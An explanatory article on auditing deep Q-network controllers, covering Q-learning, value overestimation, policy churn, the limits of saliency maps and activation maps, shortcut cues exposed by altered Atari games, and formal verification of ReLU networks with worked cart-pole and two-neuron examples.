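# Auditing deep Q-networks: why learned value-based controllers are hard to check, and what small surrogate models can show about them

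## What a deep Q-network is and what an audit of one asks

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that scores each action a controller could take, so that the controller can choose the one with the highest score. Each score estimates how much reward will follow if the controller takes that action and acts well afterwards. Researchers train DQNs by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and shifts towards the choices that earned more. DQNs date from 2013, when DeepMind used them to play Atari video games from the screen image alone. Auditors of a DQN try to establish what the trained controller does, why, and whether it can ever do something its users have forbidden.

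### States, actions, rewards and the Q-function

Cart-pole, a small balancing task, has all the parts in their simplest form. In the version that Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller tries to keep it upright. The controller has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The state, which is what the controller receives at each step, is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A sample starting state in Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* is roughly 0.012, −0.010, 0.023 and 0.015, which is almost centred and almost upright. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. *MoËT* (2019), a study of tree-shaped copies of networks, uses an older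 version that stops at 200 steps, so a perfect score is 200 in some published results and 500 in others.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A rollout is one run of a controller from a start state to the end of the episode. The controller and its environment form a closed loop, because each push changes the state from which the controller chooses its next push. One odd choice can therefore carry the cart into states it would never otherwise have reached.

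Training aims at total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The discounted return from step $t$ is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and a perfect 500-step cart-pole run is worth about 99.3 instead of 500. The Q-function of a policy $\pi$, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. For the best possible policy the function, written $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

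$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state $s'$ that comes next.

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, turns that equation into a procedure. The program starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

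Suppose the current estimate for pushing right in some cart-pole state is 20. The controller pushes right, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state where the estimates are 21 for left and 19 for right. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 21 = 21.79, which is 1.79 above the old estimate. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the new estimate is 20.179. If the pole had fallen on that step, there would be no next state, so the target would be the final reward of 1 and the estimate would drop to 18.1. Over many runs, such corrections first lower the values of states just before a fall, then the values of the states that lead to them.

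### What the deep network added

The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table with one score for each pair of state and action. This is impractical when the state is a screen image, because the program rarely sees the same image twice, and the score for one image gives no information about similar images. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. Each update changes the weights, which changes the scores for many states at once.

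This sharing lets the network generalise, but it also makes training unstable. Consecutive frames of a game are very similar, so a network that learns from them in order learns from lopsided data. Its own behaviour skews the data further. If the best-scoring action is currently "left", most new data comes from the left-hand side of the screen, and if the preference switches to "right", most comes from the right. The 2013 remedy was experience replay, in which the program stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a large memory and trains on random samples from it. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

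In 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, added a second remedy. In the update above, the estimate and its target both come from the same network, so a change that raises $Q(s,a)$ often raises the values of the next state too, and the target runs away from the estimate that is chasing it. They therefore computed targets with a separate target network, a frozen copy with weights $\theta^-$ that the program refreshes only after a fixed number of updates. Training lowers the average of

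$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

over samples from the replay memory. During training the controller usually takes the top-scoring action but sometimes a random one, so that it keeps meeting unfamiliar states. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. Training on one game took 50 million frames, about 38 days of play, with the most recent million in memory.

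The resulting networks beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games and exceeded 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. These results are historically important but long out of date as a measure of what learned controllers can do. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a system from 2020 that succeeded in 57 games. DQN is still convenient for auditing research because it is small and its parts are well understood.

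### From the screen to a chosen action

Pong, the other task that recurs in this literature, is a table-tennis game. In the Atari version, according to Farama Foundation's *Pong*, the controller moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left. The controller gains a point when the ball passes the opponent and loses one when the ball passes its own paddle. The screen is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. A game runs to 21 points, so scores lie between −21 and 21. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues reported an average of 20 for their network, −3 for an expert human and −20.4 for random play.

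The path from picture to move in the 2015 design goes as follows. The program converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four frames, because a single still image does not show which way the ball is moving. Three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick up local patterns, pass their results to a layer of 512 units. The final layer has one output per action, and each output is that action's estimated Q-value, so a single pass through the network scores everything. The greedy policy then takes the highest:

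$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a;\theta)$$

The same scheme needs a much smaller network and much less training for cart-pole. The DQN in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) has two hidden layers of 64 units and was trained for 100,000 steps.

Mnih and colleagues traced a network's Q-values through one rally of Pong. While the ball was on its way towards the paddle, all actions scored around 0.7. A moment later, with the paddle too low, "up" still scored high but "down" had fallen to −0.9, close to the reward of −1 for losing a point. The difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state is called the action gap. A large gap means that, by the network's estimate, the choice matters. The choice can also matter when the gap is small, because the top two actions may do the same thing. Atari Pong has six actions, and some differ only in whether the fire button is also pressed, which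 should not affect the paddle's movement. Two such actions can have nearly equal scores in a state where moving the other way would lose the point.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses two more versions of Pong. One is Atari Pong played from a symbolic description of the game instead of pixels. The other is a toy Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. The toy game's state has five numbers (the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the paddle's position), its actions are left, right and stay, and it ends when the paddle misses the ball. A result for "Pong" can refer to any of these versions, and a result for the five-number game is weak evidence about a network that reads pixels.

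### Scores and probabilities

Some learned controllers choose actions without estimating values. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes how Andrej Karpathy beat Atari Pong using a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons, trained with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. The network directly outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probabilities of actions that led to good results.

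A policy-gradient network outputs its policy directly, whereas a DQN outputs a Q-value for each action and the greedy policy picks the highest. Very different Q-values can therefore produce the same policy. For example, adding 5 to every Q-value in a state makes accurate estimates wrong but doesn't change the greedy choice. So checking a DQN's choices doesn't establish that its values are accurate. Values that are accurate on average can also rank two actions in the wrong order when their true values are close.

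Q-values estimate expected discounted reward, so the difference between two actions' Q-values estimates how much reward the controller would lose by taking the worse one. Action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 show a strong preference but not the size of that loss. Bastani and colleagues' method needs Q-values, so for policy-gradient networks they substitute the logarithm of each action's probability, which makes the two actions above differ by about 2.2. They justify this with a formulation of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness in the policy. For a network trained in some other way, the 2.2 need not correspond to any amount of reward.

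Even for a DQN, an auditor needs to check what unit the Q-values are in. In the Atari experiments, every positive reward was clipped to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so the Q-values measure scoring events rather than points. The two are the same in Pong. But in a game where one target is worth ten times another, an auditor who read the Q-values as points would misjudge what the controller had learned to prefer.

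### Explaining, testing and verifying

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well a system meets specific requirements. For a DQN controller, assessing those requirements means answering three questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

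One question in an audit is what the controller does, which testers answer by running it. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues tested each trained network on 30 plays of up to five minutes, with varied starting conditions and a random action one step in twenty. The random actions matter for an audit because they mean the tested controller was not quite the greedy policy. Thirty plays are enough to estimate an average score, but they provide much less information about rare failures. If 30 independent runs produce no failures, a failure rate of nearly 10% is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and even then the result applies only to the kind of starting conditions tested.

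An audit asks why the network chose an action. An explanation should give the reason in terms a person can follow, such as "it pushed right because the pole was leaning right", and it must be accurate as well as plausible. Casper and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's criterion that an accurate explanation correctly reflects the system's reason for its output or the process that produced it. One way to check an explanation is to test what it predicts. If the lean explains the push, then tilting the pole the other way while keeping the other three numbers the same should change the push. Networks are hard to explain this way because no single weight stands for "leaning right".

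One question in an audit is whether the controller can ever do something forbidden. Verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input or run in a stated set. For a toy version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues checked a decision tree, a small model copied from a network. They wrote the property "the ball never gets past the paddle" as a logical formula over the infinitely many starts with the ball in the upper half of the screen, then had a solver search for a start that breaks it. If no such start exists, the property holds. Any start the solver finds is a counterexample that anyone can replay. The tree had earned perfect reward in play, but the solver still found a counterexample, and the property held only after they made the paddle slightly longer.

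A proof establishes only the stated property under the stated assumptions. The toy Pong proof assumes a frictionless game, perfectly elastic bounces and a minimum vertical speed for the ball. Verifying a controller also does not explain why it makes any particular move.

### How much the auditor can see

An auditor's access to the network determines which of these questions they can answer. With black-box access, the auditor can only supply states and see which action the network chooses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits should have at least this much access, because queries give concrete evidence about the specific system without requiring a theory of how it works internally. Casper and colleagues, writing mainly about large generative models, object that failures outside the usual test inputs are hard to find by queries alone, and that the auditor's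 choice of queries biases the result.

The strength of the objection for a DQN depends on the size of the input. A grid of 100 values for each of cart-pole's four input numbers has 100 million points. A computer can query them all, though this doesn't check behaviour between the points. The Atari network reads 28,224 pixel values at a time, and a grid over those would have too many points to query.

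An auditor who also sees the Q-values can compute action gaps and tell a near-tie from a choice that determines the episode's outcome. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is a form of grey-box access, meaning partial access to a system's inner workings. The developer can provide the Q-values with little extra work, since the network computes them anyway. With them, the auditor can see that a disagreement between the network and a copy of it matters less where the gap is 0.01 than where it is 1.6.

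An auditor who has all the weights, called white-box access, can follow the computation inside the network, calculate which small change to an input would flip a choice, and try to prove properties of the network itself. Based on their layer sizes, a plain cart-pole network like the one above has 4,610 weights and the 2015 Pong network has about 1.7 million.

An auditor needs some information that the weights do not contain. For example, only documentation or source code can show that rewards were clipped during training. Casper and colleagues call access to such material outside-the-box access. A proof about whole runs also needs a mathematical model of the environment that specifies which state follows from each action. Bastani and colleagues had such a model for toy Pong because they wrote the game. They had none for Atari Pong, and there they proved only that small changes in the state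 do not alter the controller's individual choices.

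## Why a Q-network's choices are hard to read

An auditor who has all of a DQN's weights can compute its Q-values for any state, but these values explain less than they seem to. They are usually too high, and the top two are often nearly equal. Tools for looking inside the network produce pictures that suggest explanations, but some of these explanations have failed when tested.

### Values learned from the network's own estimates

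Each Q-learning target includes the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. The highest of several uncertain estimates is too high on average, even when each estimate is right on average.

Suppose pushing left and pushing right are both truly worth 20 in the next cart-pole state. The network's estimate of each is off by 1, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. The four possible pairs of estimates are then equally likely: 21 and 21, 21 and 19, 19 and 21, and 19 and 19. The maximum is 21 in the first three and 19 in the last, so it averages 20.5. The target for the previous action therefore averages 1 + 0.99 × 20.5 = 21.295, when it should be 20.8. With six actions, as in Atari Pong, all the estimates are too low in only one case out of 64, and the maximum averages almost 20.97.

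In this simple setting, overestimation is worst when the actions are nearly tied and shrinks when one is clearly better. If left were worth 20 and right 10, errors of 1 could not change which action had the higher estimate, and the maximum would average exactly 20.

Errors from any source can have this effect, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). They considered a state in which all $m$ actions have the same true value $V^*(s)$, with estimates whose errors cancel out across the actions. If the average squared error is $C$, then

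$$\max_a Q(s,a) \geq V^*(s) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

For estimates of 21 and 19, $C$ is 1 and $m$ is 2, so the maximum must be at least 1 too high, which it is. They also showed the effect without noise by fitting ten curves, one per action, to exact true values at a sample of states. Between those states the curves differed from the true values, and the highest of the ten was too high almost everywhere.

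An inflated value then enters the targets for earlier states. If taking the maximum added 0.1 at every state of a very long run, the excess would build up to 0.1 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99), or 9.9.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured overestimation in trained networks by comparing average Q-values with the discounted reward the finished controllers collected. DQN's values were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested, though by very different amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so steeply that the team plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and scores dropped when the overestimation began. In Pong, the values were slightly too high, but play was still optimal. The harm comes from errors that differ between actions and between states, because a uniform error doesn't change how actions are ranked.

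Double DQN uses the current network to pick the best next action and the older target network to score it, so a chance overestimate is less likely to affect both steps. The median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

Double DQN reduced overestimation but did not eliminate it. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN's values were too high in 56 of 57 games. They attribute this to the target network, which is a delayed copy of the current network and so tends to share its errors. Their method trains two sets of Q-values, each of which learns from the other. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games but did not eliminate it, and when they put the two sets in separate networks, the values were often too low. The size and even the direction of the error depend on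 the game and the training method, so an auditor cannot correct a Q-value by subtracting a standard amount.

A Q-value is thus an unreliable guide to the network's prediction of future reward, but an auditor can test it as a forecast by running the controller and adding up the discounted reward. In cart-pole, an auditor can spot some errors without a run. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can earn a discounted total of more than 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so any Q-value above 100 is wrong.

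### Near-ties and policy churn

The greedy policy uses only the ranking of the Q-values, so the accuracy it needs depends on the action gap. Suppose pushing left is truly worth 20.00 and pushing right 19.98. If the network estimates these values as 19.99 and 20.00, each estimate is within about 0.1% of the truth, but the controller wrongly pushes right. In general, when each estimate could be off by as much as $e$, the top-ranked action is certain to be the best only if the gap exceeds $2e$.

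Small gaps are normal in many control tasks, because a single poor action often does little harm when good ones follow it. Cart-pole is an extreme case. When the pole is nearly upright and the cart nearly centred, a good controller can recover from a push in either direction, so both pushes earn the same future reward and the true gap is zero. The gap becomes positive only where one of the pushes would make a fall unavoidable. In all other states, the network still outputs two slightly different numbers because its training is imperfect, and that may be the only reason the controller pushes one way rather than the other.

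A Q-network's greedy choices flip easily during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared networks with copies of themselves from one training update earlier, and counted how often the two versions picked different greedy actions in states drawn from the replay memory. For Double DQN on 15 Atari games, with three training runs per game, each update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states, even though it used a sample of only 32 remembered steps. For R2D2, a larger agent whose network has a memory, the figure was about 6%.

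Specialists underestimated how often a Q-network's greedy actions change during training. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, and the measured answer was about one. At that rate, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times over the ten million updates of a full training run. Even late in training, when scores had levelled off, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states at each update. This happened even in Pong, where play was arguably already optimal.

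Schaul and colleagues found that most of the swaps were between actions that do different things, rather than between equivalents such as moving with and without the fire button. Churn stayed high when they froze the training data, and also when they replaced the network's self-generated targets with the actual returns from play. It fell substantially under a training method that widens the gaps between action values by pushing down those of lower-ranked actions. It fell sharply when they froze the deep part of the network and trained only a linear layer on top. They attribute churn to noisy updates that, in a deep network, shift the values of all states and actions at once.

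Churn happens only during training. A network with fixed weights always picks the same greedy action for the same input, so churn does not make a deployed controller erratic. But if a developer resumes training after an audit, even briefly, the network will choose different actions in many states, and a state-by-state explanation of the audited version may no longer apply. The average score may well stay the same, since many of the changes don't affect reward.

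### Maps of the network's internal states

Researchers have tried to learn more than the scores show by examining activations, the numbers that a network's units produce while it processes an input. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied DQNs trained on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game, they recorded 120,000 states from the controller's own play, along with the activations of the 512 units in the last hidden layer. They mapped the states using t-SNE, a method that tends to place inputs with similar activations close together. They then coloured the points by features they had chosen, such as the ball's position or the number of bricks left, and looked for clusters.

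In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, the clusters matched stages of a plan. In one group, the controller was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and it stayed in that group until the tunnel was open. It then moved to clusters that differed by whether the ball was above or below the bricks. A separate cluster held states where a bug in the game lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave those states high values, as it did other tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the layer reflects how the game unfolds as well as how the screen looks.

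The maps also revealed weaknesses in the controllers. In Seaquest, a submarine earns points by shooting enemies and rescuing divers, but it must collect six divers before it gets points for rescuing them. The activations separated states with a collected diver from states without one, but having a diver did not raise the estimated value. The controller never collected more than two divers and scored about 5,000, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. In Pacman, a bonus box worth 100 points appeared in a cluster with lower values, which Zahavy and colleagues attribute to reward clipping during training.

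These findings are useful for debugging, but they are weak explanations of particular actions. A cluster of low-oxygen states shows that the last layer carries information related to oxygen, but not that the controller surfaced because oxygen was low, since the layer holds much other information and the Q-values depend on all 512 units. The colouring also depends on what the researchers thought to measure, so a cue that nobody listed would not show up as a pattern. States that never came up in play do not appear on the map at all.

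Zahavy and colleagues reduced this dependence on human judgement with an automatic version that groups the states into 15 to 25 clusters and estimates how the controller moves between them. It recovered most of the Breakout plan and fitted the data better than any of 10,000 models built on random clusters. But it describes play in broad stages, and a stage usually contains many separate choices.

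### Saliency maps and what happens when researchers test them

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the input image to show which regions affect the output most. One method computes, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Other methods blur a small patch of the screen or mask a whole object, then measure the change in the output.

For a DQN, the features that the map shows as important can depend on which output it tracks. Suppose a digit in the score display adds 0.5 to the Q-value of every action. A map of the highest Q-value would show the digit as important, though it never changes the greedy choice. A map of the difference between the top two Q-values would leave the digit blank.

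In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps and found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers. In 40 of these claims, the researchers proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested. Atrey and colleagues single out a statement from Zahavy and colleagues' analysis of Seaquest that a diver "is noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy". It is unclear what observation could show that a network had not misunderstood something.

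They then tested three explanations of their own by changing the game, using versions of Breakout and Amidar where they could set every object's position. Their agents used A2C, a relative of the policy-gradient methods, so the results are evidence about saliency maps more than about Q-networks.

In Breakout, the saliency maps were bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent aims at tunnels. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But it faded when researchers shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness depended on screen location, so it was not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels.

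In Amidar, a maze game in which the player avoids enemies, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure. When Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down, the agent's reward fell by different amounts, while the maps stayed much the same. The agent's play depended on the displayed score, but the score's brightness on the map gave almost no indication of how.

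Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance from the player had practically no relation to its brightness, and moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect, although closer enemies had also seemed brighter to human observers.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm them. This seems true for DQNs too, because the maps are computed the same way whichever algorithm trained the network. Blurring part of a screen creates an image that the game would never produce, and a network's response to that image may not show how it handles real ones.

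### High scores that rest on the wrong cues

A controller can play well for reasons that hold only in the game it trained on. An auditor can test for this by changing one thing about the game and seeing how the score changes. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool for making such changes. The games' source code is not public, so the tool overwrites values in a game's memory as it runs. It can recolour cars, stop enemies or swap one maze for another.

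The detailed scores are for PPO, a policy-gradient method, not for a Q-network. The last column shows results on the changed game for agents that trained on it from the start.

| Game and change | Original game | Changed game | Changed game, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
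| Freeway: all cars the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest result is from Pong, where the opponent's paddle was changed to stand still. The change does not affect the ball or the agent's own paddle, and agents trained on the changed game won it easily. The original agents lost heavily because they had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle.

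The score of zero in Kangaroo needs a different explanation, because agents that trained without monkeys also scored zero. The player is supposed to climb to a stranded joey, but punching monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points. Without the monkeys, the agents lost their source of reward, and they had never learned to climb to the joey. The fault was in the reward, which favoured punching, and not in how the agents read a cue.

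Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) added Q-networks in the follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested a DQN and two of its descendants, C51, which estimates a distribution of returns for each action, and i-DQN, which learns a sequence of Q-functions at once. They also tested policy-gradient agents and agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels. The comparison covered 17 games (12 for C51) and about 30 game changes, mostly simplifications, with 30 episodes per game for each agent. Every type of agent, including the three DQN types, lost a significant part of its score. A design that works from objects and their relations lost the least, about 20%. IMPALA, a policy-gradient agent with a larger network, also scored lower but still averaged above the human benchmark.

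Blüml and colleagues argue that such drops in score reveal shortcuts, which are cues that work in training for reasons unrelated to the task. A score might also fall only because the changed game is harder, so they used changes that people handle easily. In the 2024 tests, human scores rose in every changed game except Boxing, though some of those averages come from as few as three players. The team recruited 128 people for the later work.

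The argument shows that the agents depend on something in the original game that the change removed, but it does not always identify what. A network that has seen only multicoloured cars may respond unpredictably to black ones even if it never used colour as a consistent cue, and people bring years of experience with cars and balls to the comparison. Each agent also learned a single game from scratch, so the paper's title makes a broader claim about AI in general than its experiments can support. A narrower practical lesson for auditors is well supported, namely that a high score in the training game is poor evidence about which features produced it.

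### Tracing the computation

A fuller explanation would trace how the network computes Q-values from its input. Mechanistic interpretability aims to do this by looking for features (patterns of activation that represent a concept) and circuits (parts of a network that carry out a recognisable step). For Pong, a satisfying explanation might identify a feature for the height at which the ball will arrive, find the circuit that compares that height with the paddle's position, and show that altering the feature changes the move.

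Work on other kinds of network suggests that such accounts are hard to obtain. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A DQN's task is narrow, but its inputs are not fixed, because each action affects the next state. Explaining one move in Pong therefore does not explain why the controller reached that position. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and reliant on human judgement. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports relatively little interpretability work on robot controllers, and describes one attempt to match a learned policy to logical rules as small in scale.

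A cart-pole DQN with only a few thousand weights should be much easier to trace than a language model. But even a complete circuit would not give a meaningful reason for its choice between two actions of equal value.

### How the scores help an auditor

Q-values are unreliable, but they can still help an auditor decide which states to examine. The auditor can sort thousands of states by action gap and focus on those with the largest gaps. Bastani and colleagues use the same information to weight states when training a surrogate.

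The churn results make this more valuable. Schaul and colleagues point out that many Atari states offer no real choice, for instance when the character is falling and the movement buttons do nothing. In other states, several routes lead to the same result. A controller can choose a different action in any of these states without losing reward. An auditor who counted every changed action as a fault would flag many harmless changes, which the gaps can help filter out.

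A large gap is a good reason to examine a state, but a state with a small gap may still matter, because the network's values can be wrong. Overestimating every action's value by the same amount does not change the gaps, but errors that differ between actions do. In Seaquest, the network's values hardly reflected the divers, although rescues were a large part of what the controller was missing. An auditor who relied on those values would probably have dismissed the choices about divers as unimportant.

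An auditor who can run the environment can test a choice directly by starting from a chosen state, forcing the second-ranked action once, letting the greedy policy continue, and comparing the discounted reward with that of a normal run from the same state. In a game without randomness, two runs are enough to measure how much the choice was worth to that controller. If the Q-values differ by 1.6 but the rewards differ by only 0.1, the auditor has found a mistake in the network's values. If the Q-values differ by only 0.01 but the forced action loses the game, the auditor has found a state that the filter would have hidden.

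## Verifying the network directly, and where this stops working

Forcing an action and replaying the run tests one state at a time. A verifier is a program that takes the network's weights and tries to prove a statement about every state in a region at once. Verifiers often succeed within minutes for one decision by a small network, but they succeed only under much narrower conditions for a whole run, in which each action changes the next input.

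### Properties of a single decision

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a single-step property by a set of inputs $X$ and a set of forbidden outputs $Y$. A network $f$ violates the property if at least one input in $X$ leads to an output in $Y$:

$$\exists\, x \in X : f(x) \in Y$$

Their example is a robot that reads distances from a laser scanner and can go forward, left or right. Its network gives these actions the scores $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$. An obstacle stands directly ahead, so the robot must not go forward. The set $X$ contains the scanner reading for this situation, plus every reading that differs from it by no more than a fixed limit on sensor noise. The set $Y$ contains every output in which no action scores higher than forward, so $y_0 \geq \max(y_1, y_2)$. If no input in $X$ leads to an output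 in $Y$, the robot never goes forward in this situation while the noise stays within that limit.

A property of this kind constrains the ranking of the Q-values but not their size, which suits a network whose values are usually too high. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) wrote one for cart-pole networks that they trained with Rainbow, a descendant of DQN. It requires pushing right to have a higher Q-value than pushing left in every state where the cart is well inside the track and moving slowly, and the pole is near its right-hand limit and not swinging back.

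The auditor has to write $X$ as conditions on the network's inputs. This is easy when one of the inputs is the pole's angle, but "the ball is about to pass the paddle" has no simple form as a condition on 28,224 pixel values. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose controllers for computer networks partly because their inputs have clear meanings, such as the share of data packets lost.

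### Checking a two-neuron Q-network by hand

Suppose a simpler robot has one input $x$, the distance in metres to the obstacle, and two actions, forward and turn. The sensor reads 2 but may be off by up to 1, so $X$ is the range from 1 to 3. The network has two ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2 - x)$$

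$$Q_{\text{forward}} = h_1 - h_2, \qquad Q_{\text{turn}} = h_1 + h_2 + 1.5$$

At $x = 2$, forward scores 2 and turn scores 3.5, so the robot turns. The auditor wants to know whether forward scores higher than turn at any $x$ between 1 and 3.

Bound propagation passes the whole input range through the network, layer by layer. Here $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3, and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. So $Q_{\text{forward}}$ lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3, while $Q_{\text{turn}}$ lies between 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5 and 3 + 1 + 1.5 = 5.5. The two ranges overlap between 2.5 and 3, so these bounds don't yet prove which action always has the higher value.

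The overlap comes from the method. For turn to score 2.5, $h_1$ would have to be 1, which requires a distance of 1, and $h_2$ would have to be 0, which requires a distance of at least 2. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they could vary independently. The usual remedy is to split the input range and try again:

| Distance | Range for forward | Range for turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
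| 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

In each half, the lowest value for turn exceeds the highest value for forward, which proves the property. Bounding the difference directly would have avoided the split, because $Q_{\text{turn}} - Q_{\text{forward}} = 2h_2 + 1.5$, which is never below 1.5. In larger networks, the shared terms cancel only partly. Corsi and colleagues point out that two Q-values can rise and fall together, so their exact ranges can overlap even when one action has the higher value everywhere. Their method keeps splitting the input region until the ranges separate in every piece or one piece contains a violation.

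Constraint solving instead checks the network's on/off patterns. A ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once the solver fixes which units are on, the network is a linear formula. Two units have four patterns, but $h_1$ is off only if $x$ is zero or less, which is outside the range, so two patterns remain. With $h_2$ on, forward scores $2x - 2$ and turn scores 3.5, so forward could win only at a distance of 2.75 or more, but $x$ is at most 2 in this pattern. With $h_2$ off, forward scores $x$ and turn scores $x + 1.5$, so forward never wins. Forward cannot win in any pattern within the range, so the property holds.

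If the constant in the formula for turn were −0.5 instead of 1.5, the last pattern would have solutions. The solver might return the counterexample $x = 2.5$, where forward scores 2.5 and turn scores 2.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, and its extension Marabou are solvers of this kind. Other solvers use mixed-integer programming, which represents each unit's on/off state as a variable that must be 0 or 1. Many current tools combine the approaches, using bounds to rule out most on/off patterns and splitting the rest into cases.

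A verifier's yes-or-no answer may not show how close a network is to failing. In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) call a verifier repeatedly to narrow down the strictest version of a property that still holds. For cart-pole, an auditor could use this method to find the smallest lean beyond which the network always pushes the right way.

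### What the hardness result means

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. No known method solves every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A network with $n$ ReLU units has $2^n$ possible on/off patterns. The cart-pole DQN, with two layers of 64 units, has about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The 2015 Atari network has 21,632 ReLU units, based on its layer sizes.

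This result describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Over a small region many units never switch, as with $h_1$ above. An input with few dimensions also rules out most patterns. Each of the 64 units in the first cart-pole layer switches along a flat boundary, and 64 flat boundaries can cut a four-dimensional space into at most 679,121 pieces, so at most that many of the layer's $2^{64}$ (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$) patterns can occur.

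Large regions remain difficult because the bounds become very loose. In one test by Corsi and colleagues, a network's output varied by about 0.0091 over the entire input region, but Neurify, a bound-propagation tool, could only confine it to a range of width 11. Splitting the region into smaller pieces fixes this for cart-pole's four inputs, but an Atari screen would need far too many pieces, just as it would need too many queries in a grid. Corsi and colleagues' own method samples points from each piece instead of bounding the output. This is much faster and estimates what share of the region is safe, but it can miss violations, so the result is not a proof.

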